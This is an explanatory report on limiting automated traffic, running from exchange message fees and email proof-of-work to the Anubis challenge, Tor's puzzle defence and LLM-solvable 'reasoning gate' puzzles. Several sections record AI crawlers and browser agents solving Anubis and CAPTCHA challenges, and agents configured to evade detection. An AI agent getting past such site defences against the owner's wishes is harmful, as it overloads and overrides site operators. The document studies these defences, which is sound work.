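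Italy counted every order. Canada exempted registered market makers but not the high-frequency firms that make markets informally, which were among the firms that sent the most messages.

In June 2012, the American exchange Direct Edge introduced a penalty for members that sent more than 100 messages per trade. According to Friederich and Payne, the exchange dropped it after three months because the penalty could discourage members from placing orders at several prices in rarely traded shares. Khomyn and Putnins (2017) point out that exchange-traded funds always need more messages per trade than ordinary shares, so a tax on their market makers would reduce the supply of orders.

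The exemptions may be only part of the explanation. Oslo's monthly count let a trader make up for a busy day later, which Italy's daily count did not. Oslo's fee may also have been too lenient to matter. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that some members had very high ratios before the fee, up to 944 messages per trade in one stock. But they counted all messages, including exempt ones, so the exchange's own figure could have been much lower.

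Researchers also disagree about Italy. *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, which covers 2011 to 2013, found that neither the fee nor a later tax on share trades had a meaningful effect. It used German companies as its main comparison, whereas Friederich and Payne used companies from five countries, which may partly explain the difference. The evidence for benefits is weaker than the evidence for harm, since in 2017 Khomyn and Putnins knew of no study in which a message tax had improved the market.

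### What carries over to other automated systems

A trader can't increase its allowance in Oslo by using more identities, as it could with an ordinary quota. A firm with 10,000 trades may send 700,000 messages. If it splits its business equally between two members, each may send 350,000, so the total is the same. To get a larger allowance, the firm has to trade more. Oslo also ignored trades worth less than 500 kroner, which made it harder to build up an allowance with tiny trades.

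An online shop could use the same method and allow an agent 70 searches per purchase. Somebody with 100 accounts would gain little except the searches that the shop would have to allow each new customer before a first purchase. The method doesn't work for a site that people only read, because nothing on it corresponds to a trade.

The strong response to small charges is less likely to carry over to websites and AI companies. Exchange members are few, and an exchange can bill, fine or expel them. An expelled firm can't rejoin the next day under another name. A website has no such power over an anonymous crawler. AI companies have more power over their own API customers, although a banned customer can return through a reseller.

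Rule 15c3-5 could be a model for companies that host other people's agents. A host could check each payment or order before sending it, and refuse any that would exceed the customer's spending limit. The rule works for brokers partly because they could lose their licences and regulators can inspect their controls. A person who runs an agent on a home computer has no intermediary to make these checks.

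Speed bumps have the narrowest use. A delay of 350 microseconds matters when two programs are racing for the same order, but it makes no difference to an agent that takes several seconds per step. Even a much longer fixed delay wouldn't reduce how many pages a crawler can fetch if the crawler can keep enough requests in progress at once.

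## How does proof-of-work limit use, and why was it not adopted against spam?

A stock exchange can bill its members for their messages, but anyone can send email to any address, so the recipient's server has no account to charge. Proof-of-work requires computation instead of money. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the server accepts the message.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, then at IBM, proposed using proof-of-work against junk mail in 1992, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993), they looked for puzzles that take a moderate amount of computation to solve, little to check, and no less per puzzle when solved in bulk. A puzzle might, for example, take 10 seconds of processor time to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Their simplest puzzle asks for a square root modulo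 a large prime. With a 1,024-bit prime, finding the root takes about 1,000 multiplications, while checking it takes one. The sender has to derive the puzzle from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so each recipient needs a new solution.

In Dwork and Naor's proposal, each user would keep a list of frequent correspondents who could write to them without solving a puzzle. A central authority would also know a secret shortcut, and for a fee its agents would solve the puzzles for legitimate bulk mailings, such as a conference's letters to authors.

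### The hash puzzle

The cryptographer Adam Back came up with the idea independently in 1997 and described his version in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string. The sender combines the recipient's address, the date and a number into a stamp and hashes it. The stamp is valid if the hash starts with *k* zero bits. Otherwise, the sender changes the number and tries again.

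Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, so a valid stamp takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average. The recipient needs only one hash to check it, whatever *k* is, and keeps a list of recent stamps to prevent reuse. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding a valid stamp, so the scheme needs no central authority.

A 20-bit stamp takes 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 attempts on average. According to a message on the Hashcash mailing list, *Speed problem with 1.03 on Mac G4*, a fast Apple server of the time could make a 24-bit stamp in just under 10 seconds. A 20-bit stamp needs a sixteenth of the work, so the same server could make one in about 0.6 seconds. A handheld computer 360 times slower would take nearly four minutes. Each additional bit doubles the time on both machines.

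These are averages, and luck makes the actual times vary widely. Failed attempts bring the sender no closer to a solution. The chance that a stamp takes more than *x* times the average is about e<sup>−*x*</sup>, so 37% of stamps take longer than average, 14% take more than twice the average, and 39% take less than half the average. Another message on the list, *Statistics of hashcash collisions*, proposed replacing one puzzle with eight that are each three bits easier. The average time stays the same, but only 1% of senders wait more than twice as long as average. The recipient must check eight hashes instead of one.

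### How hard the puzzle would have to be

If each email requires a puzzle that takes *C* seconds to solve, a computer that runs all day can send 86,400/*C* emails. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated what *C* would have to be to limit spam. They estimated that the average computer sent about 100 legitimate emails a day, or about 60 without mailing lists, which they exempted.

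Their first calculation concerns a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs up to a dollar a day, including electricity and its internet connection. To make a profit of $100 a day with 100 machines, the spammer needs each one to bring in two dollars. At 0.005 cents per email, roughly the going rate in 2004, each machine has to send 40,000 emails a day. A puzzle that takes just 2.2 seconds to solve for each email would keep it below that number.

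But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if puzzles made spam scarce. About three in 100,000 spam emails led to a sale, so at that price advertisers would pay about $33 per sale, which someone selling mortgage leads for $50 each could afford. A machine would then bring in the same two dollars a day by sending 2,000 emails, and limiting it to that number would require a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds.

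The second calculation concerns a spammer who hijacks other people's computers and so pays for neither machines nor electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such computers. One virus, MyDoom, had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, a rate that would mean three million infected computers worldwide. A hijacked machine that only solved puzzles, and stopped whenever its owner needed the processor, would be very hard to notice. Holding spam to 1% of the 25 billion legitimate emails sent each day would mean limiting each of the million machines to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

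| | Bought computers | Hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most emails per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with the average of 60 a day | 8 times, if spammers' machines are four times as fast | 4 times |
| Senders over that multiple on one weekday | 0.62% | 1.56% |

The last row comes from the British provider's records of about 50,000 customers. Some of the heavy senders may have run mailing lists, which would be exempt. The hourly figures were worse, because spammers' machines run all night while many people switch on a computer only to write email. A limit of 250 emails a day is about 11 an hour, and 13% of customers exceeded that in some hour. A computer left on could work through the backlog later, so for many of them the puzzle would delay email rather than block it. But someone who wrote 20 emails in an hour would wait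 almost two hours for the last one to go out.

The calculation for bought computers depends on the price of spam rising twentyfold. At the 2004 price, honest users on slow machines could have sent more than 160 times the average number of emails. The calculation for hijacked computers is stronger because it doesn't depend on the price, but it is sensitive to the 1% target, which Laurie and Clayton call arbitrary. The best filters of the time let through spam equal to 6% of legitimate email. If puzzles only had to match that, each hijacked machine could send 1,500 emails a day, and a 58-second puzzle would be enough. But few people would have rebuilt the email system just to match what filters already achieved.

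Laurie and Clayton concluded that no single level of proof-of-work difficulty would stop spammers without hindering ordinary senders. They wanted the two groups to differ by many orders of magnitude, but found a difference of a factor of four or eight.

### Charging some senders more than others

Back objected that senders could be asked to solve a puzzle only when they first write to someone, much as Dwork and Naor had proposed. At 346 seconds per puzzle, someone who wrote to five strangers a day would need about 29 minutes of computing, while spammers write almost entirely to strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof-of-work alone, and that such schemes might change the figures but would add many complications. For example, a spammer who hijacks a computer could use its owner's address book to write to people who already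 accept the owner's email.

*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) instead proposes varying the puzzle's difficulty with the sender's reputation. A new sender solves a 350-second puzzle for each of the first 14 emails and a 10-second puzzle for each one after that. If a filter flags an email as spam, the sender's next 14 emails each require a 350-second puzzle. Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders needed 52. An honest sender of 60 emails a day would therefore need 52 minutes of computing, compared with almost six hours if every puzzle took 346 seconds.

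Some delays are much longer than the average. One false alarm causes 14 × 350 seconds, or 82 minutes, of delay, and someone who sends 60 emails a day would have about four a week. But the scheme doesn't need such a good filter. With one that caught only 30% of spam, a spammer who kept sending would still average about 348 seconds per email, because a new penalty would nearly always start before the last one ended. Liu and Camp tested a range of detection rates in *When Proof of Work Works* (2006) and likewise found that accuracy was not critical to the spammer's cost.

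Speed of detection matters much more. The simulation applies each penalty from the next email, but in practice recipients have to report the spam and other servers must learn of it. If that takes an hour, a newly hijacked computer with a good reputation can send 360 emails at 10 seconds each, more than the 250 that Laurie and Clayton would allow it in a day. The spammer can then switch to another hijacked computer and leave the owner of the first with the penalty.

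A filter as accurate as the one in the simulation would also stop most spam without puzzles. In 2004, the average user received about 80 spam emails and 45 legitimate ones a day. If a filter deleted 99% of the spam, less than one spam email a day would get through, equal to about 1.8% of the number of legitimate emails. The filter would also delete some legitimate email, whereas Liu and Camp's penalty only delays the sender's next messages.

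### Why email providers chose filters

By 2007, filtering services dominated the market and few people used proof-of-work, according to *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007). Liu suggests slow adoption may explain why proof-of-work had not worked, since models of it assume everybody adopts it at once. A filter helps even the first person who installs it, but a recipient who requires proof-of-work stamps when few senders make them loses most legitimate email. A recipient who also accepts unstamped email gives spammers no reason to make stamps.

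Microsoft tried to overcome this with a system called Penny Black, in which a trusted server issued a ticket for each email. Liu points out that the company could have used such a server to learn who wrote to whom, which would have deterred its competitors from joining.

It's hard to say how much Laurie and Clayton's paper contributed to proof-of-work not being adopted against spam. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009) called the idea debatable, and its writer knew of no full refutation of the paper. But spam filters were already good in 2004 and needed nobody's cooperation, so email providers had enough reason to prefer them even without the paper.

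### Specialised hardware and memory

A hash puzzle favours whoever has the best hardware. Hashing requires very little memory, so a chip designer can fit many hashing circuits on one chip and run them at once. Bitcoin, a digital currency, pays people for solving puzzles much like Back's, and its users moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards and then to chips built only for hashing. If a website or email provider sets a puzzle easy enough for a cheap phone, the owner of such a chip can solve it at almost no cost.

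Memory-bound puzzles narrow the gap by making the solver look up unpredictable entries in a table too large for the processor's small, fast cache. The processor spends most of its time waiting for main memory, whose speed varies much less between machines than processor speed does. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (2003), Dwork, Andrew Goldberg and Naor reported that their puzzle took only about four times as long on a 233-megahertz set-top box as on a 3.06-gigahertz workstation. Related puzzles, called memory-hard, need so much memory for each attempt that it is no longer cheap to fit many solvers on one chip.

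In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton recalls that the memory-bound design was meant to stop spammers from using special chips to gain an advantage over people with ordinary computers. It does nothing about hijacked machines, which are ordinary computers. Laurie and Clayton had already allowed for memory-bound puzzles in their calculation, which uses the fourfold difference that remains with such puzzles.

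### Tor's defence for onion services

Proof-of-work is better suited to the Tor network. Tor hosts onion services, which are websites that people can reach only through Tor, and it hides visitors' IP addresses from them. With no address or account to identify a visitor, the site can't count each visitor's requests. An attacker can with little effort flood it with introductions, the requests that start a connection, and each one causes a disproportionate amount of work for the site and the Tor computers involved.

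In August 2023 the Tor Project released a defence that *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) describes as dormant under normal use. When a site is under stress, it asks clients for puzzle solutions. Each client chooses how much work to do, and the site answers the requests with the most work first. Back had made a similar suggestion in 2002 for client puzzles, where the server sets the puzzle and can make it harder as its load rises. This doesn't work for email, because the recipient's server may be unreachable when the sender makes the stamp.

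Suppose a site can answer 100 introductions a second and a visitor spends five seconds on a puzzle. To keep that visitor out, an attacker has to submit 100 solutions every second, each requiring more than five seconds of work, which takes over 500 computers as fast as the visitor's. If the visitor tries again with ten seconds of work, the attacker needs over 1,000. The visitor does this work once per connection, while the attacker has to keep putting more work into each solution than any visitor does for as long as the attack lasts.

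Hijacked devices remain a problem. A botnet the size of Aisuru, with 700,000 devices, could submit 100 solutions a second and spend almost two hours of work on each. Even if its routers and cameras were 100 times slower than the visitor's computer, the visitor would need 70 seconds of work to get ahead of them.

The puzzle, Equi-X, is quick to check and is designed to reduce the advantage of graphics cards over ordinary processors. According to *Onion service proof-of-work* (Tor Project), its designer made it specifically for Tor, so cryptocurrency miners have no reason to build special chips for it. An old phone still has to compute for longer than a new laptop to get the same place in the queue.

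SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, has turned on Tor's proof-of-work defence by default in new installations since version 2.9.0. *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface* (SecureDrop) says the defence can protect a single site but can't speed up the Tor network when all of it is slow. The default setting shows that operators trust the defence, but it doesn't show how well the defence withstands a flood of requests.

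*Onions Got Puzzled* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2025) describes a set of attacks, called OnionFlation, that make a Tor site demand harder puzzles without visibly congesting it. Visitors then have to do more work even though the site has spare capacity, and Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, notes that the operator can't see the attack coming from the site's traffic. According to Lantern's summary, the attacks worked on the live Tor network, and the Tor Project has acknowledged the findings.

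The weakness comes from adjusting the difficulty, which keeps the puzzles easy in quiet periods. If a site raises the difficulty readily, an attacker can drive it up with little effort. If the site raises it less readily, it may be overwhelmed before the puzzles get hard enough. Lee and colleagues conclude that the current design can't resist both attacks at once.

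## Whom does the Anubis challenge stop?

When crawlers visit a website through household connections, the site, like an onion service, can't tell from the IP address who is visiting. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free program that makes visitors' browsers solve a hash puzzle before a website opens, after an Amazon crawler ignored the robots.txt file on Iaso's own code server and overloaded it. By July people had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. Its users included UNESCO, the video software project FFmpeg and GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux. Many people know Anubis by the cartoon of a jackal-eared girl shown while the puzzle runs.

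### A visit, step by step

Anubis runs in front of the website's own server and receives every request first.

1. Anubis checks whether the request carries a valid pass from an earlier visit. If it doesn't, Anubis applies the site's rules. Under the original settings, it challenged any program that claimed to be a browser, and left files such as robots.txt open to all.
2. A challenged visitor receives a small page instead of the one they wanted. It contains a random string, a difficulty and a script in JavaScript, the language in which web pages run programs inside a browser.
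3. The script looks for a number that, hashed together with the string, gives enough zeros at the start.
4. The browser sends back the number that worked, and Anubis checks it.
5. Anubis sets a signed cookie, called an access pass here, and the browser loads the original page.
6. The browser sends the pass with each later request, so the visitor sees no more puzzles until the pass expires, by default after seven days.

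The difficulty is the number of zeros, counted in hexadecimal digits of four bits each. Difficulty 4 takes 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 attempts on average. Difficulty 5 takes 16 times as many, the same as one of Back's 20-bit email stamps. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy, in an essay also called *Anubis*, quotes a line of the program's source code from August 2025 that sets the default to 4, but the project's own description has given 5. Many sites choose their own setting.

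Accounts also differ on whether a pass works from only one IP address. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes a puzzle that combines the visitor's address with a secret from the server. Konstantin Ryabitsev runs the servers that publish the Linux source code, so he knows Anubis well. But the pass that Ormandy decoded in August 2025 contained the challenge, the rule that had triggered it and some dates, but no address. Both accounts could be right, since Anubis can use the address in the puzzle without checking it again when the visitor presents the pass. Later versions may also work differently from the one Ormandy tested.

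The pass a visitor receives for solving the Anubis challenge does not limit how many pages its holder can fetch. Anubis requires a computation from each visitor once a week, whereas Dwork and Naor proposed requiring one for every message.

### Checks added in 2025

Since June 2025, sites using Anubis have been able to treat visitors differently according to how suspicious they look. Each rule can add points to a request's "weight" or subtract them. In an example Anubis's developer published with the change (Techaro, 2025), a request with no points passes without a challenge, one with fewer than ten points gets a light test called metarefresh, and further thresholds cover heavier requests.

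Metarefresh needs no JavaScript. The challenge page instructs the browser to load another URL after a short wait, which a browser does automatically and a crude crawler may not. Techaro's release notes for the same version also list checks on the visitor's country and on the network their IP address belongs to. These additions make Anubis partly a bot detector, with the puzzle as only one of its tests.

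### Six minutes for a week's access

Ormandy doubted that the puzzle costs crawlers anything worth counting. He took the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub, much like bookmarking it, and assumed one protected website for each. He then measured how fast a server in the free tier of Google's cloud could hash, and got about 2 million hashes a second (2<sup>21</sup>). At difficulty 4, passes for all the sites would take

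11,508 × 65,536 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds.

A server that costs nothing could therefore get a week's access to every site on the list in six minutes. GitHub stars are a poor measure of the number of websites, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, because the same server could get about 19 million passes if it ran all week.

Ormandy also found that he could reuse a solution the next day to get a second pass. The maintainer of Anubis fixed the fault within minutes of Ormandy's report.

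An obvious objection is that a crawler may need far more than one pass per site. Suppose it spreads its requests over 500,000 household addresses, and either Anubis ties each pass to an address or the crawler discards its cookies whenever it changes address. It then needs 500,000 passes, which would take Ormandy's server

500,000 × 65,536 ÷ 2,097,152 = 15,625 seconds,

or about 4.3 processor-hours. If a processor-hour costs two cents, the bill is nine cents.

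Real crawls can be larger. OSnews' *The day I logged 1 in every 2000 public IPv4* reports that the owner of a few small private services logged over 5 million requests from 2,040,670 addresses in 24 hours. Solving one puzzle for each address would take about 18 processor-hours and cost 35 cents at difficulty 4, or cost $5.67 at difficulty 5. Fetching five million 50-kilobyte pages through residential proxies would cost $750 at the median price, so the puzzles would add less than 1% to the crawler's bill.

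The crawler doesn't need a fast program, because even at a full second per puzzle, solving all 500,000 would take 139 processor-hours and cost less than three dollars. The household devices don't have to do the hashing either. On kernel.org's social network, Ryabitsev joked that a television might catch fire if it had to solve puzzles at difficulty 6. When a reader suggested that the crawlers solved them elsewhere, he agreed that they might be sending the work to a central server.

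### The burden on people

The same puzzle takes longer to solve in a browser than in an ordinary program. The programmer Farid Zakaria encountered it in 2026, when he asked a language model to read a discussion among Linux developers. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, he roughly estimated the solving time for each, assuming that an ordinary program computes 50 million hashes a second and a browser script half a million.

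| Difficulty | Average hashes | Ordinary program | Browser script | Wait a person notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds | 1 to 5 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 5 to 15 seconds |

At difficulty 4, nearly all of the wait comes from loading the challenge page and then the requested page, so an easier puzzle would hardly shorten the wait.

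Zakaria also estimated the time and energy spent on the puzzles worldwide, at two seconds and 20 joules each. If browsers solve 10 million puzzles a day, people spend about 230 years waiting for them every year, and their devices use about 20 megawatt-hours. Someone who visits ten protected sites a week waits about 20 seconds a week. The 10 million is a guess, and he also gives results for 1 million and 100 million. He assumes that a person waited for every solved puzzle, so he overstates the time people spend waiting if crawlers solve many of them.

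The challenge is a much bigger problem for people who can't get in at all. Zakaria lists text-only browsers, RSS readers and screen readers among the programs that fail because they don't run JavaScript, though many screen readers work through an ordinary browser that does. People who block cookies can't keep a pass, and people who clear them between visits have to solve a new puzzle each time.

Some browsers are also much slower than Zakaria assumed. Ryabitsev writes that at difficulty 5 a phone takes a few seconds and gets uncomfortably warm. One of his readers reported that a laptop once spent over three minutes on a puzzle from git.kernel.org. That browser was probably hashing very slowly, because bad luck can't explain such a long wait. If the average is two seconds, fewer than one puzzle in a thousand takes longer than 14 seconds.

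Techaro's *Anubis*, the program's introductory page, warns site owners that Anubis is "a bit of a nuclear response" that will block smaller scrapers and may hinder the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages. It says that in most cases they can probably use Cloudflare instead. When Ryabitsev adopted Anubis, he wrote as Ryabitsev-Prime that he hated doing so, but that alternatives such as becoming dependent on a particular vendor were worse.

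### What happened at GNOME, Codeberg and kernel.org

Iaso's explanation for Anubis's success differs from the one Ormandy attacked. When the host of the podcast Open Source Security (2026) suggested that scrapers avoid the puzzles because they are expensive, Iaso replied that "most of the time those scrapers don't actually run JavaScript". A program that only downloads pages can't get past the challenge page, however easy the puzzle is.

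An early count at GNOME's code-hosting site is consistent with this: 2,690 of 84,056 requests passed the challenge. Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026), a company blog post, gives the share that passed as 3.2% and treats it as a rough guide to how much of the traffic was automated.

But not every failed request came from a bot. Some people have JavaScript turned off or close the tab before the puzzle finishes. Others may open several pages at once and set off a challenge in each before they have a pass. Some of the bots are useful. Ryabitsev, again as Ryabitsev-Prime, counts programs that fetch link previews, check links or verify security reports as part of kernel.org's legitimate traffic.

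In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit code-hosting site, reported that Anubis had protected it reliably for many months, but that AI crawlers had learned to solve the challenges.

Crawlers also got past Anubis at kernel.org, and did so twice. Ryabitsev started with difficulty 4, and the crawlers stopped at once. After a few months they returned and solved the puzzles, so he raised the difficulty to 5. That worked for another few months, until they solved those too. He has been reluctant to raise it further because difficulty 6 takes 16.8 million hashes on average, or 34 seconds at Zakaria's browser speed.

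By late August 2026, git.kernel.org was receiving about 6 million requests a day for seemingly random commits (recorded changes to the code). Anubis turned away 66% of them, and 33% came from visitors that had solved its puzzle. Ryabitsev estimates that about 2% of the site's traffic is legitimate. If that share applies to these requests and Anubis let every legitimate one through, about 120,000 of the nearly 2 million requests that passed were legitimate, or one in 16. A solved puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a person is visiting.

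The 2% figure is partly guesswork, because Ryabitsev assumes that a request for an old commit in an obscure copy of the code probably doesn't come from a working developer. He can recognise many crawlers from such patterns afterwards, but by then each address has made its four or five requests and stopped.

The crawlers that get through keep 14 to 16 of kernel.org's 90 processor cores busy, more than all legitimate use combined. They may well use less computation than that to solve the puzzles. If each address makes four requests and needs its own pass, 2 million requests a day take 500,000 passes. At difficulty 5, Ormandy's server would need 69 processor-hours to solve the puzzles for those passes, or about three processors working all day. Browsers at Zakaria's speed would need about 12 processors.

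Anubis still saves kernel.org a lot of work. If the requests it turns away needed as much processing as the ones it lets through, crawlers would occupy about 45 cores without Anubis, half of the site's capacity. The saving could be smaller, because the 66% counted as turned away may include first requests from crawlers that then solved the puzzle.

### The French test

Site owners can only guess who passed the challenge. Fayolle and colleagues avoided this problem by sending known programs to their own test websites, each with different defences. The study ran from January to May 2026, and the programs made 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February.

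The researchers tested three kinds of program. The tools cURL, wget and scrapy download a page without running its scripts. Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer drive a real browser through steps a programmer wrote in advance. Six agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern) use a language model to decide what to do. The researchers ran these agents in 16 combinations of model and settings. Most agents had to fill in a short form and submit it with a code that changed on every visit. Crawl4AI, which is mainly a crawler, only had to report the code.

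The table gives the number of programs or combinations that each defence stopped.

| Defence | Download tools (3) | Scripted browsers (3) | Agent combinations (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking programs by the name they give | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anubis | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Google's reCAPTCHA v3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA | 3 | 3 | 12, including 2 that timed out |
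| Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to CAPTCHAs | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Prosopo and Anubis | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Turnstile and Cloudflare's bot blocking | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Anubis stopped all three download tools but nothing that used a browser. The same four combinations got past Prosopo alone and past the four defences together, so adding Anubis to Prosopo made no difference to the agents. Telling an agent to change its approach if a site blocked it did not improve the overall success rate. Settings meant to make agents harder to detect sometimes made them easier to detect, because they changed browser details in ways that looked unnatural.

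The download tools may have failed because they couldn't run the script, or because their requests included their real names, which Anubis checks before it issues a challenge. Cloudflare's bot blocking let the same tools through despite their names. The researchers suspect this was because the requests came from a university network with a good reputation.

The study tested a preliminary release of version 1.20, which introduced weights in June 2025, so it provides little evidence about checks added later. It also didn't measure how much computation the puzzles require at volume. Two seconds of hashing hardly affects an agent that spends a minute on a form, but it might affect a crawler that needs a million passes.

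Fayolle and colleagues left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity because they typically fetched pages with simple requests, as cURL does, and ran no scripts. Anubis would presumably stop these assistants. A user who asks a chatbot to summarise a protected page may then get nothing, while an agent in that user's browser can read the page.

### The browser or the work?

Anubis requires visitors to use something that behaves like a modern browser, which must then do some computation. The French results suggest that the first requirement is the one that matters. The download tools would have failed at any difficulty, while all the browser-based programs passed at the difficulty in use.

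The designers seem to have intended this. A forum comment by iAmTheTot reproduces what appears to be a passage from the documentation. The passage lists several browser features that Anubis relies on and says that requiring a fairly modern browser helps "to combat most known scrapers".

Running a browser also takes a crawler significant processor time. If a browser takes two seconds of processor time to start and load a page, it uses 64 times as much as Ormandy's server needs to solve a puzzle at difficulty 4. But a crawler doesn't have to use a browser for every page. One of Ryabitsev's readers suggested that crawlers might start one only when a site refuses a simple request, then reuse the pass for later requests.

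The best evidence that the proof-of-work matters comes from kernel.org, where crawlers stayed away for several months after the difficulty was raised from 4 to 5. The challenge required a browser both before and after the change, so something about the harder puzzle seems to have stopped them. The extra computation was probably too small to deter them, at about half a second of processor time per pass on a small server. The crawlers may have been set to give up after a fixed wait, in which case their operators only had to lengthen it. The timing could also be a coincidence, because Ryabitsev describes crawlers that come in waves and move from site to site.

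A site could test whether the hashing itself stops crawlers by giving half of its new visitors a puzzle at difficulty 1, which takes 16 hashes, and the other half one at difficulty 5. If about as many crawlers got through in both groups, the site could drop the hashing, so that visitors wait less and their devices heat up less.

### Decoys and fewer pages

Some site owners send crawlers nonsense instead of puzzles. Tux Machines' *Slop Versus Free Software and Free Software Combatting Slop* (2026) describes iocaine, a free program that generates fake text to make scraped data less useful. Its supporters hope this will make scraping unprofitable. A crawler's operator may not notice the bad data for months, if at all, so the load on any one site could take a long time to fall.

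LWN, a Linux news site, doubts that such decoys work, though it had not tried them. It argues that collecting garbage doesn't seem to deter the bots, that producing garbage still uses the server's resources, and that decoys might trap search engines that normally follow the rules.

A more modest use is to distract crawlers. In reply to Ryabitsev-Prime, the owner of a code-hosting site described putting links to iocaine on every page, which doesn't make ordinary visitors wait any longer. Crawlers still read the real pages, but some of their requests go to decoys, which take almost no processing. If a third of their requests went to decoys, the load from crawlers would fall by about a third, provided that the crawlers didn't make more requests to compensate.

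Ryabitsev is instead reducing the number of pages that crawlers can request. The main Linux repository has about 1.48 million commits, and kernel.org hosts about 922 copies of it, so commit pages alone have some 1.4 billion addresses, nearly all of them duplicates. He is turning off some features and restricting those that use a lot of server resources, especially for visitors who don't log in. He is also considering storing finished pages for older commits so that the server doesn't have to regenerate them. Anyone who wants the whole history can already download it with a single command.

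## Can a puzzle be made costly for language-model agents?

Anubis's puzzles take a crawler very little computing time because computers hash so quickly. Running a language model takes far more computation, and every agent has access to a model. Some researchers therefore propose puzzles that can be solved only with a language model, so that a visitor has to generate tokens instead of computing hashes to get access.

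Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, developed a system that requires an agent to solve a puzzle before it gets the page it asked for. They assume an attacker who wants to scrape or overload the site and knows how the site generates its puzzles, but not the random choices used in each one.

### Four criteria

Kumar and colleagues judge puzzles by four criteria:

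- **Asymmetry:** the site can create and check a puzzle cheaply, but solving it is expensive.
- **Scalability:** the site can produce billions of different puzzles and serve them without much extra work.
- **Robustness:** web searches, memorised answers, solver programs and low-paid workers offer no cheap way round, and checking an answer doesn't expose the server to attack.
- **Compatibility:** the site can adjust the difficulty, and an agent that handles only text can take part.

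They find that existing puzzles all fall short.

| Puzzle | Main objections |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Image-reading models and paid workers solve them, while text-only agents can't see them |
| Hash puzzles | Graphics cards and botnets solve them cheaply, and some agents can't run the hashing program |
| Logic puzzles | Ready-made solver programs can answer them |
| Programming problems | They are expensive to create, and the server has to run untrusted code to check an answer |
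| Mathematics and science problems | Experts have to write them, so there are too few, and answers can be hard to grade |

The objection to hash puzzles also threatens any puzzle for language models, because some models are far cheaper to run than others.

### How the word puzzles work

The site picks a random word and gives one clue for each letter, drawn from different subjects. In an easy example, the clues lead to the *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, whose first letters spell "isles". Harder puzzles have ten or more clues. If the letters don't form a word, the model has to use more tokens to work out which clue it got wrong.

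A language model writes the puzzles in advance. In the main tests this was often o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Three models of different strength then try some sample puzzles, which are labelled easy if all three solve them and hard if only the strongest does. The puzzle-writing model receives these labelled examples, along with random words and subjects, and writes puzzles in bulk. Another model call checks that each puzzle has a solution. When an agent answers, the site only has to compare two short strings.

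The model that generates the puzzles has to be fairly capable. GPT-4o, an older model that answers without long reasoning, wrote puzzles with no solution 46% of the time. The rate was 4% for o3-mini and zero for the stronger o3.

### Results

On the hardest puzzles, o3-mini used about 4,900 model tokens to write each puzzle, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to reach a correct answer. Kumar and colleagues give the ratio as 9.2, the highest they measured. The average ratio was 6.4 for reasoning models and 5.2 for the others.

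These ratios are far smaller than the average of 65,536 to one for an Anubis puzzle at difficulty 4. With a ratio of nine, an attacker can do damage just by requesting puzzles and ignoring them. A million abandoned puzzles would waste 4.9 billion model tokens that the site pays for. The site could reuse puzzles, but then attackers could collect the answers.

Kumar and colleagues also tried the puzzles on their own website. Browser agents got in on all ten attempts with each model, taking an average of 2 minutes 35 seconds with o3-mini and 4 minutes 50 seconds with o3. Agents that connected through a tool server, which lets a model call outside software directly, also succeeded every time, in 30 and 17 seconds respectively. The browser agents therefore probably spent most of their time operating the page.

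People did much worse than agents, succeeding in two of ten attempts without internet access and six of ten with it, and taking about 11 minutes on average. This suggests that hiring people to solve the puzzles would be impractical, but also that the puzzles hinder people more than agents. Kumar and colleagues would let people skip the puzzle by logging in or by using a device that can prove it is genuine, but an attacker who can buy accounts could then skip it too.

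### Small models and repeated tries

Kumar and colleagues report how often each model solved puzzles of mixed difficulty and how much text it wrote. Dividing the average length of an answer by the success rate gives the average amount of text a model writes per correct answer if somebody keeps requesting new puzzles until it solves one.

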